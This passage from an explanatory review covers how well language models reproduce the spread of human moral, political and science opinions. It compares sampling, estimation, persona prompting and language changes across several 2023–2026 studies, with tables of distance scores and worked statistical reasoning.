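At a temperature of 1, which Dillion and colleagues used, answers are drawn from the model's unaltered probabilities. If a model gives the answer −3 a probability of 97 percent and −2 the remaining 3 percent, about 485 of 500 answers will be −3. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the share of −3s only to 91 percent. A much higher temperature would produce more variety, but it flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, whether or not anybody holds the views it makes more common.

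Asking a model the same question more times doesn't capture human disagreement either. As the number of answers grows, the share of each answer approaches the probability the model assigns to it, which may be far from the share of people who would give that answer. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, describe such answers as repeated samples from one system, not additional respondents.

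The results of Dillion and colleagues are close to the worst case. If a model always gives the same rating, its total variation distance from people is 1 minus the share of people who chose that rating. The four models' distances were between 0.54 and 0.65, the same as for a model that never varied and matched 35 to 46 percent of people. Guessing that all nine ratings are equally popular would give a distance of about 0.5 on a scenario with a typical spread. By this measure, 500 answers from GPT-5 are no better than that guess, which requires no knowledge of the scenario. They are much better by Wasserstein distance, because the model picks the right side of the scale.

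The same thing happened on the 36 family-values items with fixed answer options, where the prompt told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. So the problem isn't only that the earlier prompt asked for the model's own rating and never mentioned other people. With all 32 countries pooled, 500 such answers had a total variation distance of 0.52 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Llama 3.3 70B. Every run starts from the same prompt with no record of earlier runs, so about 40 percent of the answers will be "agree" only if the model gives "agree" a 40 percent probability each time. But post-training rewards the single best response, and the best guess about a random participant is the most common answer. If the model gives that answer every time, each guess is reasonable, but the sample doesn't show how people disagree.

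### Asking for the distribution

The alternative is estimation, and Dillion and colleagues compared several ways of doing it.

The most direct prompt asks what share of participants would choose each rating from −4 to +4, and the model returns nine probabilities that add up to 1. Another prompt asks only for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings. The researchers then draw 1,000 values from the matching bell curve, which is cut off at the ends of the scale, and round each value to the nearest rating. A longer version also asks for the skewness, the heaviness of the tails and the position of any second peak. The blend averages the shares from the first prompt with the distribution from the bell curve.

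The bell curve can misrepresent how answers are distributed, as it does for the server item from the beginning. People's answers were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. Even if a model gives both numbers exactly, the cut-off bell curve produces about 18, 47, 30 and 5 percent, a total variation distance of 0.26 from the actual answers. The curve peaks at the mean, but the most common answer is at the end of the scale. The curve also can't represent a public split into two camps.

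Blending can cancel such errors. If the same model's stated shares were 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, their distance from people's answers would be 0.20, but the average of the two distributions would be 0.04 away. Blending is also fairly safe, because the blend can never be farther from people's answers than the two distributions are on average.

The table gives the results on the 144 scenarios, with total variation distance first and Wasserstein distance second. Lower is better.

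| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 own answers | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 |
| Stated shares | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Longer version | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 |
| Blend | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 |

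For GPT-3.5, the mean and standard deviation worked best. For GPT-4o-mini, the blend had the lowest total variation distance, but the mean and standard deviation had a slightly lower Wasserstein distance. For GPT-5, stated shares and the blend worked equally well. For Qwen, the mean and standard deviation had the lowest total variation distance, and the longer version had the lowest Wasserstein distance.

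Asking a model for the share of people who would give each answer seems to work only if the model is capable. By Wasserstein distance, the shares stated by GPT-3.5 and Qwen were further from people's answers than 500 repeated answers from the same model were. Qwen also returned usable shares for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. On the 73 scenarios where every method worked for Qwen, only the longer version had a lower Wasserstein distance than the repeated answers (0.91 against 1.10), although all the methods had a lower total variation distance. The general advice to ask for the distribution is therefore sound for the three OpenAI models, but for Qwen it depends on the measure. A researcher with a new model would need some human data to choose the method.

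The two halves of the human sample differ by 0.23 points, which implies roughly 45 raters in each half. Two groups of that size would have a total variation distance of about 0.15. At 0.27, GPT-5 does much better than a uniform guess but does not match the human raters as closely as one half of them would match the other.

The newly written scenarios were harder, with a distance of 0.31 for GPT-5's stated shares, which implies about 0.23 on the originals. Rewriting made little difference to the errors in the average ratings, and people disagreed only slightly more about the new scenarios. The models' training text may have helped them more in predicting how ratings of the original scenarios were distributed than in predicting the average ratings, but the data can't confirm this.

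A model could score well on these distances without predicting which acts people disagree about. The spread of human ratings is fairly similar across scenarios, so assuming a standard deviation of 1.35 every time could be enough, though none of the methods in the table tests this. The correlation between predicted and actual standard deviations across scenarios is more informative. It was 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. GPT-5's predictions therefore account for about 28 percent of the variation in how much people disagree. This is meaningful, but the models predict average judgments much better.

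GPT-5 tended to state lower confidence on scenarios that divided people (a correlation of −0.44 with the standard deviation of their ratings) and on scenarios where its stated shares were further off (−0.39 with total variation distance). By contrast, its confidence was useless for finding errors in its average ratings. GPT-3.5's stated shares tended to be less accurate when it was more confident.

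### Base models and post-trained models

All the models in the table are post-trained. If post-training causes the narrowing, base models should give more varied answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this in 2026 on 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The questions are about economic inequality, so applying the results to moral disagreement is an inference.

The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of three models, Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3. Each model emulated and estimated the answers of the American public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only estimated the answers, since its base version isn't public. The table shows averages over the public and the six groups, again with total variation distance first and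 Wasserstein distance second.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 / 0.457 | 0.458 / 0.703 | 0.236 / 0.492 | 0.213 / 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.415 | 0.372 / 0.573 | 0.278 / 0.605 | 0.285 / 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.443 | 0.427 / 0.643 | 0.223 / 0.460 | 0.185 / 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 0.142 / 0.267 |

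The uniform baseline is 0.271 / 0.582. Base models were better at emulation in every pair and for every group. Post-trained models were better at estimation except in the smallest pair, where the two versions were about equal.

The post-trained models' emulated answers were also very repetitive. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how many pairs of neighboring words any two answers to the same question shared. The overlap was 8 to 14 times as high for the post-trained models as for the base models, even though the post-trained models ran at a temperature of 1.5.

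However, the base models were not very accurate, even though they did better than their post-trained versions. They beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 by total variation distance. Sorting free-text replies into answer options probably makes emulation look somewhat worse than it is. Still, for anyone who only wants the response distribution, asking a strong post-trained model for an estimate is the better choice, because Claude's estimates were closer to people's answers than anything the base models produced.

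The researchers also prompted the two kinds of model differently, using an interview transcript for the base models and an instruction for the others, which could explain part of the gap. In a separate check, they took the probabilities of the answer letters directly from Qwen3 models of several sizes. The base version was better at every size, which makes it less likely that the prompts or the sorting explain the whole gap.

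Emulation also has to reproduce the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the distance between the models' answers for two groups, for example Democrats and Protestants, with the distance between the same groups in the survey. They did this for all 15 pairs of six groups. The base models put the pairs in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, but shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size. The post-trained models were less accurate about the order (0.35 to 0.59) and roughly doubled the differences.

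Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret the doubling as stereotyping, but the loss of variety within groups could also produce it. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans support a tax, a distance of 0.20. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would put every Democrat in favor and every Republican against, a distance of 1, even though it correctly identifies what most Democrats and most Republicans think. The 70 percent for base models may be too high because chance inflates the differences between the emulated groups. With about 80 usable answers per group, two groups with identical opinions would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone.

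Claude estimated the opinions of some groups better than others. Compared with the uniform baseline, its estimates reduced total variation distance by 65 percent for very liberal Americans, 48 percent for the public as a whole and only 26 percent for very conservative Americans.

The same may hold for moral questions, because the narrowing comes from how developers train the models, and nothing in that explanation is specific to economics. The moral data of Dillion and colleagues also fit, since their post-trained models were generally better at estimation than at producing varied answers, but they tested no base models. The narrowing could be stronger for moral questions because developers also train assistants in how to respond to them. Differences between groups could also be harder to reproduce. Opinions on inequality follow party lines closely, which gives a model an easy cue for each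 group's answer. A base model probably lacks that cue for a question about breaking a promise to a friend, so it might produce a realistic spread of answers and still get the differences between groups wrong.

### The same verdict for different reasons

People who disagree about an act often disagree about why someone did it. A whistleblower may seem dutiful to one colleague and vindictive to another. Wu and Dreher used such disagreements to test whether models that match people's verdicts also match the motives people attribute to the person they are judging.

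In the scenario, a physician bills a health insurer for treatments that never happened. A colleague, Dr. Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. Two human samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated Bauer's moral character and motives from 1 to 6 in earlier studies. The motives were duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility, meaning a wish to harm the physician. Five models rated Bauer on the same scales under persona prompting, with 200 personas for each version of the story and each human sample.

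Most models reproduced the broad pattern that Bauer looks better for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. The correlations between the models' and people's average character ratings were 0.90 to 0.95 for the smaller human sample, but each correlation uses only four averages, one per version of the story. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

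The results for motives were different. The table lists how much each rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent, with the smaller human sample for comparison.

| | Character | Helping others | Hostility | Duty | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 |
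| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 |

People thought better of Bauer when Bauer reported the fraud, but they rated Bauer no more inclined to help others and somewhat more hostile. All five models rated Bauer more inclined to help after reporting, and three rated Bauer less hostile. The exaggerated moral ratings in the previous section were easy to correct by scaling them down, but scaling can't correct these errors, because multiplying a model's +2.60 increase in willingness to help by a positive number never gives zero.

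Perceived hostility was also more weakly related to the models' ratings of character. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the other motives held constant. Among the models, the change ranged from −0.07 to +0.01 points, and the difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the human effect is small, and the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which can distort such estimates. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 percent of responses gave the maximum on all three duty questions. The difference in the motives that people and models perceived is therefore better evidence than the difference in how those motives relate to character ratings.

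The personas hardly changed the models' ratings. A 15.7-year difference in a persona's age moved a model's ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. Simulated respondents who differ only in age, gender and student status give nearly the same opinion of Bauer, and few respond as a suspicious colleague would. Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis, and they studied only one scenario, so the size of these gaps could be quite different for a less admirable act than reporting fraud. The direction of the gaps fits these models' general tendency to rate good acts too high.

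### Whether the answers fit together

Matching every item separately still leaves out which opinions go together. Suppose half the public approves of abortion and half approves of assisted dying. Everybody who approves of one may approve of the other, or nobody may. In general, if shares $p$ and $q$ of the public approve of two practices, the share $s$ who approve of both can be anywhere in the range

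$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\; s\;\le\;\min(p,\,q).$$

Estimation as Dillion and colleagues practiced it has a serious limit. Even if a model stated the correct shares for all 144 scenarios, they would not show whether the people who condemn one act also condemn another. Emulation can show this in principle, because each simulated respondent answers many items.

To measure how well this works, Libovický had his four small models answer all 143 questions from the World Values Survey in one conversation, repeated the conversation many times and treated each repetition as a respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, more than 10,000 in all, and summarized them with two numbers. The first measures how strong the correlations are overall, and the second measures how far the whole set is from that of a human population. The table compares three of his set-ups with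 Americans and includes the differences between countries for scale.

| | Squared error of the averages | Strength of correlations | Distance from human correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, score only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Between human populations | 0.009 to 0.069 | about 1.66 | 0.64 to 0.95 |

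Mistral 7B's average answers differ from Americans' about as much as one Western country's differ from another's. But the correlations between its answers differ from Americans' much more than those of any two of the human populations compared differ from each other, including Americans and Iranians. Its simulated respondents are too consistent. One who gives one traditional answer gives nearly all of them, while real people combine opinions less predictably. Each conversation included the model's earlier answers, which may have made the later ones more consistent with them.

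Libovický's figures don't quite support his conclusion that all the models impose a more rigid structure than people do. Llama 3 8B's correlations were about as strong as people's when it reasoned first, and only about half as strong (0.90) when it gave just a score. In both cases, the distance between its correlations and the human ones was about 1.3. A model's correlations can therefore be roughly the right strength overall and still connect the wrong opinions.

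In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for groups instead of individuals. They used 193 questions from the same survey and ten groups, including Germans, women, liberals and old people. They calculated each group's average answer to every question, then checked which averages rise and fall together across groups. If the groups that value family most also value authority most, answers to the two questions are positively correlated.

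One study compared two ways of making a model answer like members of a group: persona prompting of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and OpinionGPT, a set of models trained further on answers that members of each group had posted on Reddit, for example in a forum for questions to Germans. OpinionGPT came closer to the human response distributions on single questions, while persona prompting came slightly closer to the correlations between questions. Neither reproduced those correlations. A researcher who had checked only single questions would have picked OpinionGPT and missed this failure. However, the groups overlap and each correlation is calculated from ten averages, so the small difference between the methods is weaker evidence than the failure of both.

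Both correlation studies used small models, and the World Values Survey mixes moral questions with questions on politics, religion and national pride. Neither study asked a model to estimate the correlations directly. A future study could ask a strong model what share of the people who object to abortion also object to assisted dying, and compare its answer with the survey. GPT-5 estimates the spread of opinion on a single act far better than it reproduces that spread by role-playing respondents, so estimation might also work better for pairs of acts.

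## Whose moral views the models match across countries and groups

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), the first large study of whose opinions language models resemble, covered only Americans. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to poll questions with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, on topics from abortion to automation. The gap between the models and these groups was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained further on human feedback leaned left. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups whose views the models reflected worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not close the gap.

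Their score is based on Wasserstein distance. For a set of $Q$ questions, with $W_q$ the distance on question $q$ and $K_q$ its number of options,

$$A=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\left(1-\frac{W_q}{K_q-1}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 1, but mediocre matches also score high. On the server item, which has four options, guessing equal shares gives a distance of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0.83.

Later researchers kept the score but tested newer models and many more countries, and some changed how they asked the questions. Santurkar and colleagues read a model's opinions from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. Because those probabilities are often badly calibrated, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) instead had the models state the share of people who would choose each answer. Most of the international surveys are only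 partly about moral views, since they also ask about politics, trust and religion.

### Family values in 32 countries

The international part of the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues is the most clearly about morality of these tests. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the average answer in each of 32 countries to 36 items from the International Social Survey Programme, all with fixed answer options and all on family life and gender roles. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, so the models can't have memorized these results, though earlier rounds of the survey may have helped them.

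Across all items and countries, GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the real averages, and Llama's had a correlation of 0.50. But Llama had a lower mean squared error, 0.34 compared with 0.43 for GPT-4.1. On the American scenarios, the correlations were between 0.93 and 0.97.

The table shows how GPT-4.1 did in some of the countries.

| Country | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
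| United States | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Sweden | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| South Africa | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| India | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Denmark | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Greece | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Japan | 0.34 | 0.84 |

GPT-4.1 had its smallest error for the United States, but its correlation was higher for ten other countries, including Russia and Bulgaria. Its estimates were further off for Denmark and France than for India and South Africa. Llama's errors were smallest for India (0.15) and South Africa (0.16), and France and Japan were among the five worst countries for both models. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models match Western countries and fail elsewhere, at least when the prompt names the country and asks for an estimate.

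GPT-4.1's stated confidence tended to be higher for countries where its estimates were closer to people's answers, with a correlation of −0.42 between average confidence and average error. For Llama, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant.

### Why the correlations fall

Most of the drop from about 0.97 to 0.60 appears even for Americans alone, where GPT-4.1 reaches only 0.69 on the family items, so cultural differences between countries can't explain most of it. Sampling error can't explain the drop either, because with about 1,400 respondents per country, a national average is accurate to roughly 0.03 points.

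A better explanation for much of the drop is that the average answers to the family items are closer together than those to the American scenarios. The correlations, regression slopes and errors that Dillion and colleagues report imply that the averages for the family items have a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, or 16 percent of the length of the answer scales, which are about four points long. The averages for the American scenarios have a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 points on a scale eight points long, or 35 percent.

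Relative to the length of the scale, the models' errors are about the same. GPT-4.1's typical miss for Americans is 0.5 points on the family items, and GPT-5's is 1.0 points on the scenarios, which is about 12 percent of the scale in both cases. If errors of that size were purely random, the correlation to expect would be

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{0.35^2+0.125^2}}\approx 0.94 \quad\text{for the scenarios and}\quad \frac{0.16}{\sqrt{0.16^2+0.125^2}}\approx 0.79 \quad\text{for the family items.}$$

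The narrower range would then account for about half of the drop between the scenarios and the American family items.

The rest of the difference could come from the kind of question. Most people agree that an act such as shaking a baby is wrong, while the family items are about how people should live. The prompts also asked for an estimate on the family items but for the model's own rating of the scenarios. Because the two data sets also involved different models, the remaining difference can't be divided among these causes. Culture probably matters for the last drop, from 0.69 for Americans to 0.60 for all countries, and much more for Greece and Japan.

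### From countries to individuals

Dillion and colleagues also tested how well Llama predicted individuals' answers. They sampled 500 respondents from each country, 16,000 in all, and prompted Llama with a persona based on each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and the type of place they lived in. The correlation between the simulated answers and the real ones was 0.28.

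Even a good model would have a fairly low correlation here, because people in the same country disagree. The reported figures imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, compared with 0.64 for the national averages. Somebody who knew every national average exactly, and predicted that average for everyone in the country, would reach a correlation of about

$$\frac{0.64}{1.25}\approx 0.51.$$

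Llama's estimates of the national averages have a correlation of 0.50 with the real averages. If they were used in the same way, as a prediction for everyone in the country, the correlation would be about 0.50 × 0.51, or 0.26. The personas reached 0.28, so the six personal traits added almost nothing to what Llama could estimate from the country alone.

The personas had a mean squared error of 1.84, which is worse than the roughly 1.56 that predicting the overall average of 2.86 for every person and item would give. One reason is that each persona had to pick a single option, and a wrong pick can be several points away from the real answer.

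The ranking of countries also changed. Llama's personas were most accurate in Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. India and South Africa, where Llama estimated the averages best, were among the five countries where its personas were least accurate. This can happen because errors for individuals grow with disagreement within a country, even if the model gets the average right.

Adding up the personas' answers also gives a poor estimate of the response distribution. With all countries pooled, the total variation distance from people's answers was 0.37 for the personas, 0.24 when Llama stated the shares directly, and 0.13 when GPT-4.1 did.

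### Country, class and religion in Europe

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined which people's views are closest to the models' own answers, whereas the family-values study asked models what people in a country think. They put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The questions cover personal values, gay rights, gender equality, climate change and trust. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, in English and with no persona, and used its most common answer.

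They then compared these answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To score a person on each question, they divided the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. Someone one step away from the model on a five-option question scores 0.8. The main analysis excludes eight question wordings that at least one model always refused to answer.

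Averaged over the ten models, Swedes had the highest score and Bulgarians the lowest, 0.090 below. On a five-option question, Bulgarians were therefore on average about 0.45 steps further from the models than Swedes were. Scandinavians and central Europeans generally scored higher, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries scored lower.

Differences within the population were smaller but consistent. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, who had the lowest score of any social group. People who said they lived comfortably on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those at the other end of the scale. Scores also rose with education and interest in politics, and were lower for religious people and the unemployed. Women scored only 0.010 higher than men.

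Wightman and colleagues tried to predict each person's score from their country, from 15 social characteristics such as class and religion, and from both. Country alone explained from 7 percent (Mistral Large) to 28 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in scores. The 15 characteristics alone explained at most about as much as country did. Country and the characteristics combined explained from 28 percent (DeepSeek V4) to 43 percent (Claude Opus 4.7).

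The researchers did not calculate separate shares for education, income or religion. Such shares would be hard to interpret. Educated people tend to earn more, and religion differs greatly between countries, so the share credited to each factor would depend on which others the calculation had already taken into account. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so two people with the same country, income and religion can still differ greatly in how far their views are from a model's.

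Swedes don't seem to score higher only because Sweden has more people of the kind that models resemble. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix, the differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Some imbalance remained, mainly in religion, but it would need to have a large effect to explain the remaining differences.

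The choice of questions affected the result much more. On 21 items about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to follow rules, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. The country effect therefore seems to come largely from the other questions, which are about public issues. Most models express support for gender equality and gay rights when they answer at all, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why religious people score lower.

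The scores are a poor guide to which model is closest to Europeans. They ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, which is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer. The differences between groups are more reliable, since they were stable when the researchers allowed for variation in the models' answers.

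### Naming the country or changing the language

A model that gives the same answer to everyone can't match both Sweden and Bulgaria. Liu and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they compared eight models' estimates of the share of people choosing each answer with the actual shares in 66 countries, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), but scored only 0.817 for China. It was furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

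Liu and colleagues used the average response distribution of all the countries as a benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to American opinion as this average was. It was closer than the average to opinion in some other rich countries, but further from opinion in most countries.

They then tried to move the models' answers towards the views held in each of ten countries, either by translating the prompt or by telling the model to pretend to be from that country. The table gives the scores for China and Germany, averaged over all eight models and for GPT-5 alone.

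| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language, no country | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

For the average model, translating the prompt into the local language helped as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. Across all ten countries, using the local language raised the score in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. But naming the country helped GPT-5 much more than translation did, and once the prompt named the country, translation added almost nothing. Including five real response distributions from China as examples raised the average score for that country to 0.860 in English and 0.877 in Chinese, but researchers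 need survey data to do this.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found much less benefit from language. They put 101 questions from the same survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries, and the models had to choose one option per question. They compared four prompts, which either changed only the language, said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from the country, or asked how someone from the country would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model's answers to people's answers, compared with asking in English with no country named. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means that the answers moved further away.

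| Model | Language only | User from the country | Answer as if from the country | How would someone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking how someone from the country would answer worked best for three of the four models. Gemini's result is less certain than it looks, because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the questions with this prompt. For Claude, the choice among the prompts that named the country made no difference.

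The two studies disagree about language partly because they measured different things. A stated distribution can shift by a few percentage points when the language changes, while a single chosen option changes only when another overtakes it. Liu and colleagues also selected countries where the survey used only one language. In the language-only test, Wedgwood and colleagues compared the models' Spanish answers with those of everyone the survey had interviewed in Spanish, whatever their country. Spanish alone doesn't indicate whether a model should describe Argentina or Mexico.

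Giving a single answer also limits how close a model can get to people's views. With the best prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance from people fell from 0.34 to 0.27. On the server item, even the best single answer would have a distance of 0.27, so some of the remaining distance comes from disagreement among people that no single answer could represent.

Naming the country helped most for countries whose answers are far from a model's usual ones, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. When GPT-5.4 was asked how someone would answer, the gain was only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Great Britain. Naming the country moved Qwen's answers further from people's in all three. There was less room for improvement in these countries, but Qwen's results show that a prompt can also make a model exaggerate what is special about a country.

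The gains also depended on the topic. GPT-5.4 recovered most of the differences between countries in religiosity, placing the Arabic-speaking countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. On trust in institutions, it placed several low-trust countries too close to the average, did not reproduce the unusually high trust in China and overestimated trust in India. A single figure for how well a model matches a country can therefore hide the difference between good estimates of religious values and poor estimates of political trust.

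Models built for a particular language did no better on that language than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi, asking each how someone from the country would answer. Jais moved slightly away from the answers of people in the three Arabic-speaking countries. These models were small (Jais and YandexGPT have about 8 billion parameters), so the comparison doesn't show what a large model trained mainly on Arabic text could do.

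## Agreement with public opinion on science

A model can answer many science questions correctly and still misjudge public opinion on them. A model that attributes global warming to human activity agrees with both climate scientists and most Americans. A researcher who compares its answer only with the public's may conclude that it can predict public opinion, when it may only be reproducing the scientific consensus.

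### Facts, trust and permission

Some science questions have a settled answer, such as whether human activity causes climate change. Others measure how much people trust scientists. A third group covers what society should do, such as whether a government should allow genetically engineered crops.

A model can match the public simply by giving the correct answer only on statements that have a settled one. Trust in scientists varies from person to person, and a model can't infer it from scientific knowledge. In the World Values Survey tests in the previous section, GPT-5.4 estimated religiosity better than trust in institutions, so trust in scientists may also be hard to estimate. Whether to allow a technology, such as editing the genes of embryos, is partly a moral question, so items of this kind have more in common with moral items than with questions about the causes of warming.

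### When the consensus is also the popular answer

Suppose a share $e$ of experts and a smaller share $p$ of the public accept a statement. If a model's answers are distributed like the experts' answers, its total variation distance from the public is

$$\tfrac12\big(|e-p|+|(1-e)-(1-p)|\big)=e-p,$$

which is the expert–public gap. A model that always gives the consensus answer has a distance of $1-p$. Guessing that half the public accepts the statement has a distance of $|p-\tfrac12|$. The consensus answer therefore beats that guess only if more than three quarters of the public accept the consensus.

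*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2023), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, includes figures for two such statements. More than 90 percent of climate scientists think that human-caused global warming is happening, so they accept both statements.

| Statement | US public | Expert–public gap | Error if the model always agrees | Error of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
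| Global warming is happening | 74% | more than 16 points | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| It is mostly human-caused | 61% | more than 29 points | 0.39 | 0.11 |

A model that repeats the scientific consensus predicts public opinion on whether warming is happening about as accurately as a guess that the public is evenly split, but it is much less accurate than that guess on the cause of warming. The same model would match the public almost perfectly on a statement that nearly everybody accepts, such as that the sky is blue on a sunny day.

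Many Americans also do not know how widely climate scientists agree. In the same survey, 58 percent of Americans knew that most scientists think global warming is happening, but only 20 percent knew that more than 90 percent of climate scientists think human-caused warming is happening.

### Imitating Americans

In *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether persona prompting reproduces people's beliefs about global warming. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as respondents to two nationally representative surveys, from 2017 and 2021. Some prompts described only the respondent's demographic traits, while others added how important global warming was to them, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew about the scientific consensus.

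When the simulation used only demographic traits, nearly all the simulated Americans believed that global warming was happening, compared with about 73 percent of real Americans, according to a summary by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, which helps run the surveys. A model would produce roughly this result if it repeated the scientific consensus for everybody. Adding attitudes to the demographic traits brought the answers much closer to the survey, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

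With both kinds of information, GPT-4 predicted beliefs and attitudes about global warming with 53 to 91 percent accuracy, depending on the item. On whether warming is happening, a program that answered "yes" for every respondent would be right about 73 percent of the time, so only accuracy above that level is evidence that GPT-4 can identify the doubters.

The added attitudes also nearly give away the answer, since someone who thinks that scientists disagree about warming is more likely to doubt it. Researchers could still use this method to predict answers to a new question, but only for respondents who have already answered related ones.

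Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much one such hint helps. They used 64 disputed factual statements, on subjects from health to the supernatural, which 564 Americans rated in 2018 from −3 ("certainly false") to +3 ("certainly true"), with no zero. The researchers grouped statements whose ratings were correlated, then told each model a respondent's traits and one of that person's ratings. The table shows the average error of GPT-4o mini in three of the groups and over all nine.

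| Information about the respondent | Ghosts | Health | Conspiracies | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 2.03 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Traits | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Traits and a belief from another group | 1.44 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Traits and a belief from the same group | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

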